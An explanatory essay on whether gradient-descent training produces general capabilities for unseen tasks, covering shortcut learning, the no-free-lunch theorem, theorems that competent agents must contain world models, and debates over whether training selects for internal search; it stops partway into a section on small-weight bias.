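# Whether gradient-based training produces general capabilities for unseen tasks

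## What it means to generalize to an unseen task

A machine learning system generalizes when it performs well on cases that were not in its training data. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers only to improve the network's results on a set of examples. Even so, some networks do well at kinds of problem that nobody trained them on, while others fail when the background of a photograph changes. The difference matters to anyone who wants to predict what a system will be able to do.

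### How training works

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are, and it is usually large when the network gave the correct answer a low probability. The training program computes the loss on a small group of examples, called a batch, and works out how a slight increase in each weight would change it. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The weights w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss on the batch, ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase, and η is a small step size. Gradient descent repeats this step, often many thousands of times. To pretrain a language model, developers apply gradient descent to a very large body of text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one),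 and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The resulting model is called a base model. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a problem, a person or a program scores them, and the update to the weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

Training adjusts the weights using only the batches and the scores. Two networks that give the same answers on everything in training have the same loss, even if they compute those answers differently.

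### Unseen examples, unseen tasks and changed environments

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, together with the frequency of each kind. Before training, developers commonly set aside a random portion of the data, often a fifth, and score the finished network on it. This tests the network on unseen examples, meaning new draws from the training distribution. If the held-back sample is large, the score on it will be close to the score on any further draws from that distribution, but this statistical guarantee does not extend to data from outside it.

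An unseen task is a kind of problem that was absent from the training distribution. A familiar task in a changed environment is different, because the question stays the same but the data come from another camera, hospital or kind of writer. Researchers have no single vocabulary for this. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language, lists six types of generalization, with "cross-task" separate from "cross-domain" and "robustness". Tasks can also be unseen to different degrees, which *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) grades using small letter puzzles. One operation turns APPL into NCCY by moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and another turns NCCY into CCYN by moving the first letter to the end. A test can repeat the operations practised in training, combine them in a new way, or use operations that training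 never included.

Success on unseen examples does not carry over to the other two tests because a random split puts the same accidental regularities into both parts of the data. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes this problem in programs that detect fake news and sarcasm. The length of a text helped to predict its label, and the usual 80/20 split could not reveal that the programs were relying on length, since length was just as useful in the held-out 20%.

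Models that score almost the same on a standard test can differ widely on unfamiliar examples of the same task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details of the training run. On the standard test, a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs with the subject and object swapped, where the model must recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

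D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found similar behavior in image classifiers in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of a standard network, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on the ordinary test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation across copies of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images. They also trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from training. The copies' performance again varied more than it had on the standard test.

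These results concern changed environments. Unseen tasks raise the same difficulty, but with a shift in the distribution of tasks instead of samples. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats them this way. The model trains on tasks from one region of a task space and is then tested on tasks from outside it. A model that can handle new environments may still fail on new tasks. For example, an eye-disease classifier that works with every camera on the market may still be useless for a different disease, because nothing in its training required it to represent anything about that disease.

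### A committee of three

Suppose a network must learn to predict the outcome of a three-member committee's vote. Its input is three bits, one for each member, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the first bit is the chair's vote. The true rule is the majority of the bits. Eight patterns are possible, but in all the available records the other two members have never jointly outvoted the chair. The records therefore lack the patterns 011 and 100, and on the remaining six, "majority of the bits" gives the same answers as "copy the first bit".

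Those six patterns leave exactly four functions that fit perfectly, one for each way of filling in the two missing answers:

| Votes | Majority | Copy the first bit | Majority, with a veto for the chair | Majority, or the chair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
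| 011 (never recorded) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 (never recorded) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four earn full reward in training. They would also earn full marks on any records the developer held back as a test, and a million more records from the same committee would not distinguish them. So reward alone gives no reason to expect the general rule over the shortcut. The two give different answers when the chair loses a vote.

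Abbe, Bengio and colleagues study this kind of problem formally in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), and one of their examples is also a majority of three votes with some patterns withheld. They point out that training need not find the true function, and that the answer on the withheld patterns depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

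### The no-free-lunch theorem and the reply to it

A family of results called no-free-lunch theorems shows that even a better learner could not do without such a bias. David Wolpert gave the best-known version for learning from examples in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). For yes-or-no problems, averaged over all possible target functions with each counted equally, every learner is right exactly half the time on inputs outside its training set. Wolpert concluded that cross-validation, the ordinary practice of choosing the method that does best on held-back data, does no better on this average than choosing the method that does worst.

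For a finite set of inputs, the proof is by counting, as in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). There are 2ⁿ yes-or-no functions on n inputs. For any input missing from the training set, the functions that fit the training set can be grouped into pairs that differ only on that input. Whatever the learner predicts there is therefore right for exactly half of these functions.

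The committee example illustrates the theorem. There are 2⁸ = 256 functions from three bits to one. Each recorded pattern halves the number that still fit, so six patterns leave four. Two of the four give 1 on 011 and two give 0, and the same holds on 100. A learner that always guesses "majority" gets both missing patterns right if the true rule is majority, neither if the chair decides alone, and one in each of the other two cases. Averaged over the four functions, it gets half of the missing patterns right, as does a learner that always guesses "copy the first bit" or any other rule.

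Wilson (2024), in *How do we build a general intelligence?*, observes that people sometimes take the theorems as an argument that no single model can be good at many real-world problems, and then argues the opposite. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, makes the case at length. It argues that the theorems average over all functions uniformly, but real problems do not come from a uniform draw. It measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data in some fixed programming language. Almost everything in a uniform draw is patternless, since at most one string of bits in 512 has a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections and ordinary data tables, counting the size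 of the network as part of the compressed file. The labels shrank far too much to have come from a uniform draw. They also rearranged tables (of flight delays, for example) into small pictures, and networks designed for photographs learned them well.

This shows that the theorem does not prove broad learning impossible. It helps the committee much less, because all four rules have short descriptions, so knowing that real problems are structured does not single out the right one. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner cannot learn and test cases outside the training distribution on which a trained model fails, and their argument addresses the former. In the compression experiments, they trained a network on each dataset, which is evidence that one learning method can work on many problems. Showing that a single trained network can handle a problem it was not trained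 on would take further evidence.

*Simple* means short in some language. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias, so a preference for simplicity is itself a substantive assumption about which models are good. For example, "majority" might well be the shortest of the four rules in a language with a built-in word for counting votes, but "copy the first bit" is easily the shortest in a language that can only read single bits.

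### Shortcuts and general capabilities

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution because of a regularity that may not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) made the term standard and grouped many scattered failures under it. In one case, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, so the classifier could guess reasonably well from the hospital while learning little about pneumonia.

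The hospital case is in one respect worse than the committee case. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish situations in which several rules do equally well in training from situations in which the shortcut does better than the intended rule. The committee case is the first kind, because the chair's vote adds nothing to a correct count. The hospital case is probably the second kind, because the hospital's identity carried information about the label that the lungs in a blurry image might not, and a network that didn't use it would have had a higher loss.

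A general capability, by contrast, is a learned mechanism that gives good performance across many tasks, including unseen ones. Researchers can test for a shortcut by identifying the regularity it relies on and building cases where that regularity fails but the right answer remains clear. If a network relied on the shortcut, its accuracy will fall towards chance, or below chance if the regularity now predicts the wrong answer. A network with the general mechanism should lose little accuracy, and should keep its advantage on tasks with the same underlying structure but different surface features.

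Passing one such test is weak evidence. Testing the committee network only on 011 cannot distinguish "majority" from "majority, or the chair alone"; a test on 100 is also needed to identify the true rule. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that a high score outside the training distribution can be an accident. Claims about particular shortcuts need the same care. Geirhos and colleagues reported that image networks judge objects mostly by texture and largely ignore shape, and for years this was a textbook example. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues removed shape, texture and colour cues one at a time, instead of making the networks choose between conflicting cues, and concluded that the networks rely mainly on local shape.

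Most real networks lie somewhere between a pure shortcut and a fully general mechanism. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) measured where systems fall in this range by deleting every noun from pairs of sentences, which often leaves a human reader unable to judge whether one follows from the other. They then computed how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept, from 0% (guessing) to 100% (no loss). On MNLI, whose crowd-written sentences contain telltale cues such as negation in contradictions, every system that answered directly kept between 36% and 72%. On ANLI, whose annotators wrote sentences specifically to fool strong models, the same systems kept 14% to 29%. The one model that reasoned before answering showed almost no gap (43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI), though it was tested on only 400 items per task. Memory of old test questions does not explain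 the pattern, because it reappeared in all eight large language models on newly written items that none of them could have seen. The same model can therefore appear to rely on shortcuts much more on one dataset than on another, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis interpret their results as reflecting the benchmark more than the model.

Two questions remain. The first is what good performance requires. In the committee example, a network that is right on all eight patterns must compute majority, however it was trained. Selection theorems extend this kind of reasoning to agents that must succeed across a whole family of tasks. The second question is which rule gradient descent finds when several would work equally well, as when the network only had to be right on six patterns.

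## Theorems on what a broadly competent agent must have learned

An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in some environment. Several researchers have tried to prove that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must contain information about how its environment works.

### The good regulator theorem and Wentworth's programme

The best-known early attempt comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove that designing a regulator, a device that keeps some system steady, requires a model of that system. Engineers had regarded such a model as optional. Their theorem states that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same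 structure.

The proof establishes much less than the title suggests. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the system as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system in one fixed way. That response may be the same for every state. For example, suppose a playground swing has a brake that stops it from any position. A regulator that always keeps the brake on is extremely simple and makes the swing perfectly predictable, but nobody could work out from it how a swing moves.

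In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposed a research programme to find better theorems about the kind of agent that a process such as natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit will favour in a broad class of environments. He calls any such result a "selection theorem". His examples include the coherence theorems, which say that an agent placing bets behaves as if it assigned probabilities and values to outcomes and maximized expected value, provided no other strategy does better in every outcome. He also lists the good regulator theorem and his own repaired version, Gooder Regulator. Wentworth concedes that the existing theorems have gaps and that the assumptions of the coherence theorems do not quite fit real agents. He leaves open whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal architecture.

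A selection theorem in Wentworth's sense can state what the best-performing agents have in common without mentioning selection. Applying such a theorem to a trained system requires the further assumption that training brings the system close enough to the best performance for the theorem to hold.

### How an agent's choices reveal a probability

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed an old dispute in AI over whether intelligent agents need an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could arise from reacting to it directly, without internal representations. Many later developers built "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without a separate component for predicting consequences. Accurate models of real environments are hard to learn, so general agents would be easier to build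 without them.

The theorem applies to simple environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in. At each step the agent picks one of at least two actions. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, and they never change. The agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these transition probabilities with a limited error, which is enough to simulate the environment under any course of action.

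A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which requires the agent to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals, n, is the depth of the goal. A goal may also allow alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent picks each action deterministically, based on the goal and the history so far.

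An agent is competent, with a failure rate limited to δ, if its chance of success on every goal of depth up to n is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.04 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, a competent agent must succeed at least 48% of the time. Because the standard is relative, an agent can fail at goals no agent could achieve and still count as competent.

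The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens with probability P, and an observer wants to find out P. The observer gives the robot the goal of either raising its left arm first and then having the door open at most k times in N pushes, or raising its right arm first and then having the door open more than k times. The robot must return to the closed door before each push. Raising an arm commits the robot to one alternative, and it can't change the odds afterwards because each push succeeds with probability P. The better first move therefore depends only on which outcome is more likely.

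With ten pushes and P = 0.7, the door opens more than six times with probability 0.65 and more than seven times with probability 0.38. The best agent therefore raises its right arm for every k up to 6 and its left arm from 7 onwards. An observer who varies k and sees the switch at 7 can infer that P is about 7/10, without ever watching the robot push a door. An agent with δ = 0.04 must achieve at least 96% of the best possible success rate, so it must switch at the same place. At k = 6, raising the left arm would succeed 35% of the time and raising the right arm 65%, so the left arm would achieve barely more than half of the best rate. Such an agent can choose wrongly only where the two alternatives are almost equally likely, which happens only when k is close to the expected number of successes, NP.

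### How accurate the model must be

Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to get into position and act and one for the outcome, and the opening move adds one more. N attempts therefore make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. If P̂ is the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The formula comes from the standard deviation of the number of successes in N attempts, which is √(NP(1 − P)). A competent agent's switch can lie at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from NP. Dividing this distance by N converts it to an error in the probability, and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound.

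| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Attempts N | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 51 | 25 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 5001 | 2500 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 5001 | 2500 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 51 | 25 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 5001 | 2500 | 0.002 |

A tenfold gain in accuracy takes a hundredfold increase in depth. The row with δ = 0.90 is more surprising, because an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success, but does so on every goal of depth up to 5001, must still contain P to within 0.03. As Richens and colleagues note, an agent with any failure rate below 1 must contain an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough. This result depends heavily on the agent meeting the standard on every goal. If an agent never succeeds at one achievable goal, then δ = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing about that agent.

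The guarantee is weak for rare events. With P = 0.01 and n = 51, the permitted error of 0.02 is twice the event's probability, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. In 25 attempts, an event with a probability of one in a hundred never occurs 78% of the time, so an agent that ignores it still makes the best choice for every k. Ignoring the event leads to worse choices only at much greater depth. Over 2,500 attempts, for example, the event should happen about 25 times. The theorem also doesn't account for how much an event matters, which can be a great deal even for a rare accident.

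### One-step goals and an experiment

Agents with one-step goals need no world model. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal whenever the target must come about immediately after its first action, and they prove that its choices can't be used to bound any transition probability. Such an agent only has to pick the action that makes the target most likely, and it can do that without knowing how likely the target is. The proof imagines an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any transition probability between 0 and 1. The good regulator's constant policy is consistent with this result, since it can succeed when control is immediate. In this family of results, agents have to model the environment because their goals take several steps.

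Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each length. They then gave the agents a simplified version of the bets, at depths from 10 to 600, and reconstructed the transition probabilities from the answers.

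For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, as expected, since asking harder questions cannot reveal more than an agent has learned. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still recovered a usable approximation. The errors are less impressive than they look, because the averages cover every combination of state, action and next state, and with 20 possible next states the average probability is only 0.05.

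The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a world model from behaviour. It provides little evidence about whether world models arise by themselves, because these agents were designed to have one. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its record and then planned with the estimates. The experiment doesn't show what a model-free agent would have learned from the same experience.

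### Average regret, random choices and hidden states

Real agents fail completely at some things, and many choose partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that allows for both. It keeps the bets about how often a transition occurs, but requires low regret only on average, weighting every transition and every threshold k equally. Regret here is the fraction by which the agent's success falls short of the best achievable.

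Nayebi's argument starts from a single bet. If one side wins with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, an agent that picks the wrong side 6% of the time wins 72% of its bets. This is 96% of the best achievable rate, so its regret is 0.04. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can choose wrongly. On a nearly even bet, though, wrong choices barely lower the win rate, so low regret doesn't limit how often the agent makes them. He therefore fixes a margin γ and uses only bets in which each side's probability of winning is at least γ away from one half.

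For bets on N attempts and an average regret of δ̄, the average error of the recovered model is then at most

t/√N + δ̄/c, plus a term that shrinks like 1/N,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Setting γ = 0.25 gives t ≈ 1.73 and c ≈ 0.67. With δ̄ = 0.04, the two main terms are 0.35 and 0.06 at 25 attempts, and 0.035 and 0.06 at 2,500 attempts. Nayebi writes that the bound tightens as the goals get longer, but the regret term δ̄/c does not contain N and stays where it is. A larger γ lowers it, but c is always less than 1, so for an average regret of 0.04 the bound can never fall below 0.04. The bound of Richens and colleagues, for an agent whose regret is at most 0.04 on every goal, is already down to 0.01 at 2,500 attempts and goes on falling towards zero.

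The difference arises because an agent can have low average regret while being badly wrong about a few transitions. For example, an agent that bets perfectly on 96% of transitions and very badly on the other 4% has an average regret of no more than 0.04, and longer goals do not correct its mistakes about the 4%. The worst-case standard excludes such an agent. The average standard is far more realistic, since evaluations of AI systems usually report averages, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the agent has most transitions roughly right, with no guarantee about any particular one.

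Nayebi also covers agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment, a case that Richens and colleagues left open. A robot that sees a closed door may not be able to see whether it is locked, so its choices reflect a mixture of the two possibilities, and an observer cannot infer a single transition probability from them. Nayebi replaces transitions with tests, in which the environment runs a given series of actions and the agent bets on whether a given observation will follow. An agent with low average regret must choose the likelier outcome on most bets where one outcome is clearly likelier. But its choices don't reveal the probabilities themselves, since Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which the best bets are always the same.

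To estimate probabilities, an observer must also ask the agent to choose between a test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced from low to high, the average squared error of the recovered probability is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average regret. For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, which means a typical error of at most 0.15.

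### Memory and changed environments

An agent that can't observe everything needs memory. Nayebi shows that if an agent's memory doesn't distinguish between two histories that call for opposite bets with clear odds, the agent must lose on at least one of them. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result about environments that change without notice. The agent may be in any of several versions of an environment and isn't told which. Suppose that good behaviour in two of the versions passes through the same state, and that every good action there in one version is a bad action in the other. An agent that performs close to the optimum in both versions must then reach that state with different memories. Its action depends only on the goal and its memory, so with identical memories it would act the same way in both versions and do badly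 in at least one.

Yamin and colleagues built a small test, ForkWorld, in which a corridor leads to a fork and the goal is to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In one version the up and down controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. An agent without memory could succeed half the time by always pressing "up" at the fork, but the one they trained succeeded only 19% of the time. An agent that also received its last few positions and actions reached 88%, and two agents with recurrent memory, a running summary that the network maintains, reached 75% and 78%.

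They then tried to identify which version of the environment an agent was in from its internal activity at the fork. On the first visit this worked no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor distinguishes the versions. After an agent had entered an arm and come back, the accuracy showed the separation that the theorem requires, at between 97% and 100% for the agents with memory and 50% for the one without.

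The success rates also depended on training in ways the theorem does not cover. The theorem rules out only near-optimal performance, and a memoryless agent could have scored 50%. Yamin and colleagues present the 19% as a confirmation, but they attribute the shortfall to contradictory training signals at the fork, which kept the agent from settling on either arm. Training also limited the recurrent agents. A recurrent agent given the version label outright still reached only 78%, while a memoryless agent with the label succeeded every time.

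Memories that differ between versions need not amount to a world model. To get one, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is sufficient to predict how well each action would serve a family of one-step probe goals. They prove that an observer could then decode approximate transition probabilities from the memory. This assumption is close to the conclusion, since the value of each probe is itself an expected result of the next transition. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on the memory of one recurrent agent mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. For the memoryless agent, the decoder did no better than that guess.

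In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent with low regret across a rich enough family of interventions on (changes to) its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model specifies which quantities influence which others, and transition probabilities alone don't always contain this information. For example, an environment's state might include a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading. To pursue goals in the unchanged room, an agent needs to know how the two change together from one step to the next. If someone holds a match under the thermometer, the agent must know that the temperature affects the reading and not the reverse.

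Richens and colleagues conclude that handling changes in the environment takes strictly more knowledge of it than handling new goals in a fixed environment. An eye-disease classifier that works with every camera but is useless for a different disease doesn't contradict this, because a change of camera is one narrow kind of environmental change, and the theorem concerns agents that can handle a very wide range of them.

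### What competence on the test goals leaves open

All these theorems assume the agent is already competent. They don't show that training produces such an agent. Whether gradient descent does so depends on the solutions it tends to find as well as on what the tasks require. It is also hard to check that a real system meets the assumption, because regret compares the agent's success with the best achievable, which nobody knows for most real environments.

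The theorems do support predictions of failure. An agent that had no way of learning some part of its environment's dynamics must do badly on some of the goals that depend on that part, so a forecaster who knows what a system's training could not have taught it can name goals at which it will fall short. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks where the dynamics are too complex or unpredictable to learn.

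Richens and colleagues observe that their proof uses only a small set of simple goals, and they suggest that an agent that learns to achieve such goals has learned enough about the world to generalize, in principle, to any task. If this held in practice, developers could train an agent on a small set of simple goals and expect general competence. But the theorem shows only that the agent's policy, the rule that maps goals and histories to actions, contains this information. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish whether the agent uses the information, for instance to plan, so the theorem does not by itself predict success on unseen tasks.

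A crude agent shows how wide this gap can be. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and allowing 25 attempts gives each transition 25 informative thresholds, for a total of 50,000 bets. A programmer could build an agent from one table that lists the correct opening move for every bet and another, with 400 entries, that lists the next action on the route from any state to any other. This agent would perform perfectly on all 50,000 bets, and an observer could recover an approximate world model from its choices. But if asked to choose between two repair procedures, each a chain of different actions that must all succeed, it would have no entry to consult. The probabilities needed to compare the procedures are implicit in the first table, but the agent has no way to work them out.

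The two tables are an extreme case of a shortcut, since they work only on the listed goals. The table satisfies the theorem as well as a model of the environment does. A learner with limited capacity or a preference for compact solutions might well find the model first, because it needs 2,000 numbers where the table needs 50,000 entries. This argument is plausible, but it relies on the learner's inductive bias rather than on the theorem.

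The internal structure an agent must have also depends on the family of tasks it is good at. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test. The committee's missing patterns are a small example. A real-world agent's goals might never test whether it can recognize rare accidents, or whether it knows which of two quantities that have always moved together causes the other. A developer who wants to rely on one of these theorems has to ask which goals the system has been good at, and whether success at them depends on the knowledge that the new task needs.

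### World models as an explanation of emergent abilities

Richens and colleagues offer their theorem as support for an explanation of emergent abilities, meaning abilities on which smaller models score near chance and larger ones score well above it. They argue that an agent has to learn an implicit world model to achieve low regret on many training tasks, and that it could then use this world model for tasks it never practised. This would account for abilities that no one trained for, and the explanation is attractive because it requires only simple goals to start with.

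The theorem supports the first half of the explanation for agents that achieve low regret on sufficiently varied multi-step goals. The second half needs a mechanism that applies the model to new goals. The agents in the 20-state experiment had a built-in planner, so the experiment cannot show that training would create such a mechanism. Experiments that train networks on planetary orbits come closer to a test, because researchers can check whether a network that predicts well has learned a law it can use elsewhere.

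The explanation also does not account for timing. The guaranteed error falls gradually, in proportion to 1/√n, with no jump at any depth. A gradual improvement in the model could still cause a sudden improvement on some task, for instance if the task requires many correct predictions in a row. The timing of that jump would depend on the task and on how quickly training improved the model, neither of which the theorem specifies. The theorem gives forecasters a reason to expect broad competence and knowledge of the environment to grow together, but it does not predict which new ability will appear or at what model size.

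## Arguments about which solutions gradient descent reaches

Predicting that training will produce a broadly competent agent requires an argument about gradient descent. The usual candidate is a selection argument, an inference from "training rewards X" to "the trained network has the property that produces X".

### The selection argument

For general capabilities, the argument runs as follows:

1. A general mechanism for solving problems lowers the loss on many different tasks.
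2. One general mechanism is more compact than many special-purpose ones.
3. Training favours compact solutions over bulky ones that fit the data equally well.
4. Therefore, training on sufficiently varied tasks produces general mechanisms.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave an influential version of the argument with all three premises in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They were mainly concerned with networks that themselves search through possible plans or outputs and choose one that scores well by some internal standard. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer.

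John Wentworth, who proposed the selection theorems programme, broadened the conclusion from search to general problem-solving. He also argued that training would favour compact solutions because they need only some of the weights. The rest can take any value, so more weight settings implement such a solution and training is more likely to reach it.

Quintin Pope suggested a different reason on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. He hypothesized that gradient descent favors general circuits because more of the training examples reinforce them. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation.

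### Why varied tasks might reward search

Hubinger and colleagues support the claim that generality pays with a small model. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N task instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses, in which case the instances must share them. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits to every instance. Each instance then receives

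(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and each bit of search takes 100 bits of training. With ten instances, tuning alone gives each of them 1,000 bits, and adding one bit of search would take ten bits of tuning away from each. With 1,000 instances, tuning alone gives each only ten bits, while using all the training for search gives each 100. Search gives each instance more bits than tuning does once there are more than 100 instances. More importantly for unseen tasks, search still contributes its 100 bits on a new instance that needs a completely different policy, while the tuning contributes nothing.

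Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Real tasks overlap, so a habit tuned on one often helps with another, and a network might handle widely varied tasks by combining partly reusable habits. The model also assumes that training allocates its bits optimally, which is much of what the selection argument is meant to show. In 2019, they thought most networks of the time would consist of tuned rules of thumb, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it.

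### When the general solution is the compact one

A network that has to get through one long, complicated maze, for example, could store every turn, or it could contain a procedure for finding a path through any maze. The procedure is more compact for a long maze, because it stays the same length while the list of turns grows with the maze. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a strong enough pressure towards short descriptions could produce a general maze-solver from training on a single maze. Similarly, a single chess strategy, looking ahead along the promising lines of play, works in all of the game's vast number of positions.

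For other tasks, a general algorithm is no shorter than a task-specific one. A few rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so a general search program would be longer. If the labels in a dataset are random, they have no pattern to compress, and the network can only memorize them.

Compactness can also favour a shortcut, such as "copy the first bit" in the committee example. The general rule is more compact only when the training data contain so many exceptions to the shortcut that storing the shortcut and its exceptions takes more room than storing the rule. The argument from compactness therefore requires training tasks on which the available shortcuts fail often enough, and a large number of tasks does not guarantee this.

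### Program length and the cost of computation

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, disputes the claim that training favours short programs. Search counts as a short program because description length ignores running time. For example, one very short sorting program shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items.

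Developers of neural networks fix the amount of computation in advance, and gradient descent optimizes the weights within that limit. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Comparing candidate plans would take computation that the network could have used to produce a better direct response. Even if search makes for a shorter program, that brings no advantage, because the network has the same number of weights either way. Vendrov therefore expects training to produce something more like "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" than a search over plans. He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where there may be no alternative to search that takes less computation.

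Wentworth replied that efficient search rarely lists complete plans and evaluates each one. He defines general-purpose search as any process that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store finds a free hour first, then picks a shop near where they will already be. They ignore most of the constraints at first, solve the easier problem, and use the answer to narrow down the full one. A maze-solver can do the same by ignoring the walls and first trying the corridors that lead towards the exit. Wentworth argues that this method generates useful rules of thumb for many kinds of problem, and that the rules depend more on the environment than on the goal, so a network can reuse them for new goals. Search also divides problems into smaller ones of the same kind. Planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle includes planning one from Los Angeles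 to Sacramento, and a network that can apply one procedure to any pair of cities needs only one copy of it.

Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what counts as "search", a word Vendrov would not use for a procedure that considers only a few dozen options. His objection covers only search, so it leaves room for general mechanisms that compute an answer directly, as counting votes does. Wentworth's reply makes general search look practical, but it assumes that training favors compact solutions, which Vendrov doubts.

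Vendrov's fixed budget also describes current systems less well than those of 2022. Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and each token gives them more serial computation. Hubinger and colleagues had expected networks that can save and recall intermediate results to be more likely to develop search. Researchers have since found signs of planning inside some trained networks.

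### Small weights and the example of two cues

Vendrov proposes instead that gradient descent favours small weights rather than short programs. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) summarizes earlier research that reached the same conclusion for squared error, a loss equal to the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. A network with two weights is enough to show how this preference works and how it can affect generalization.

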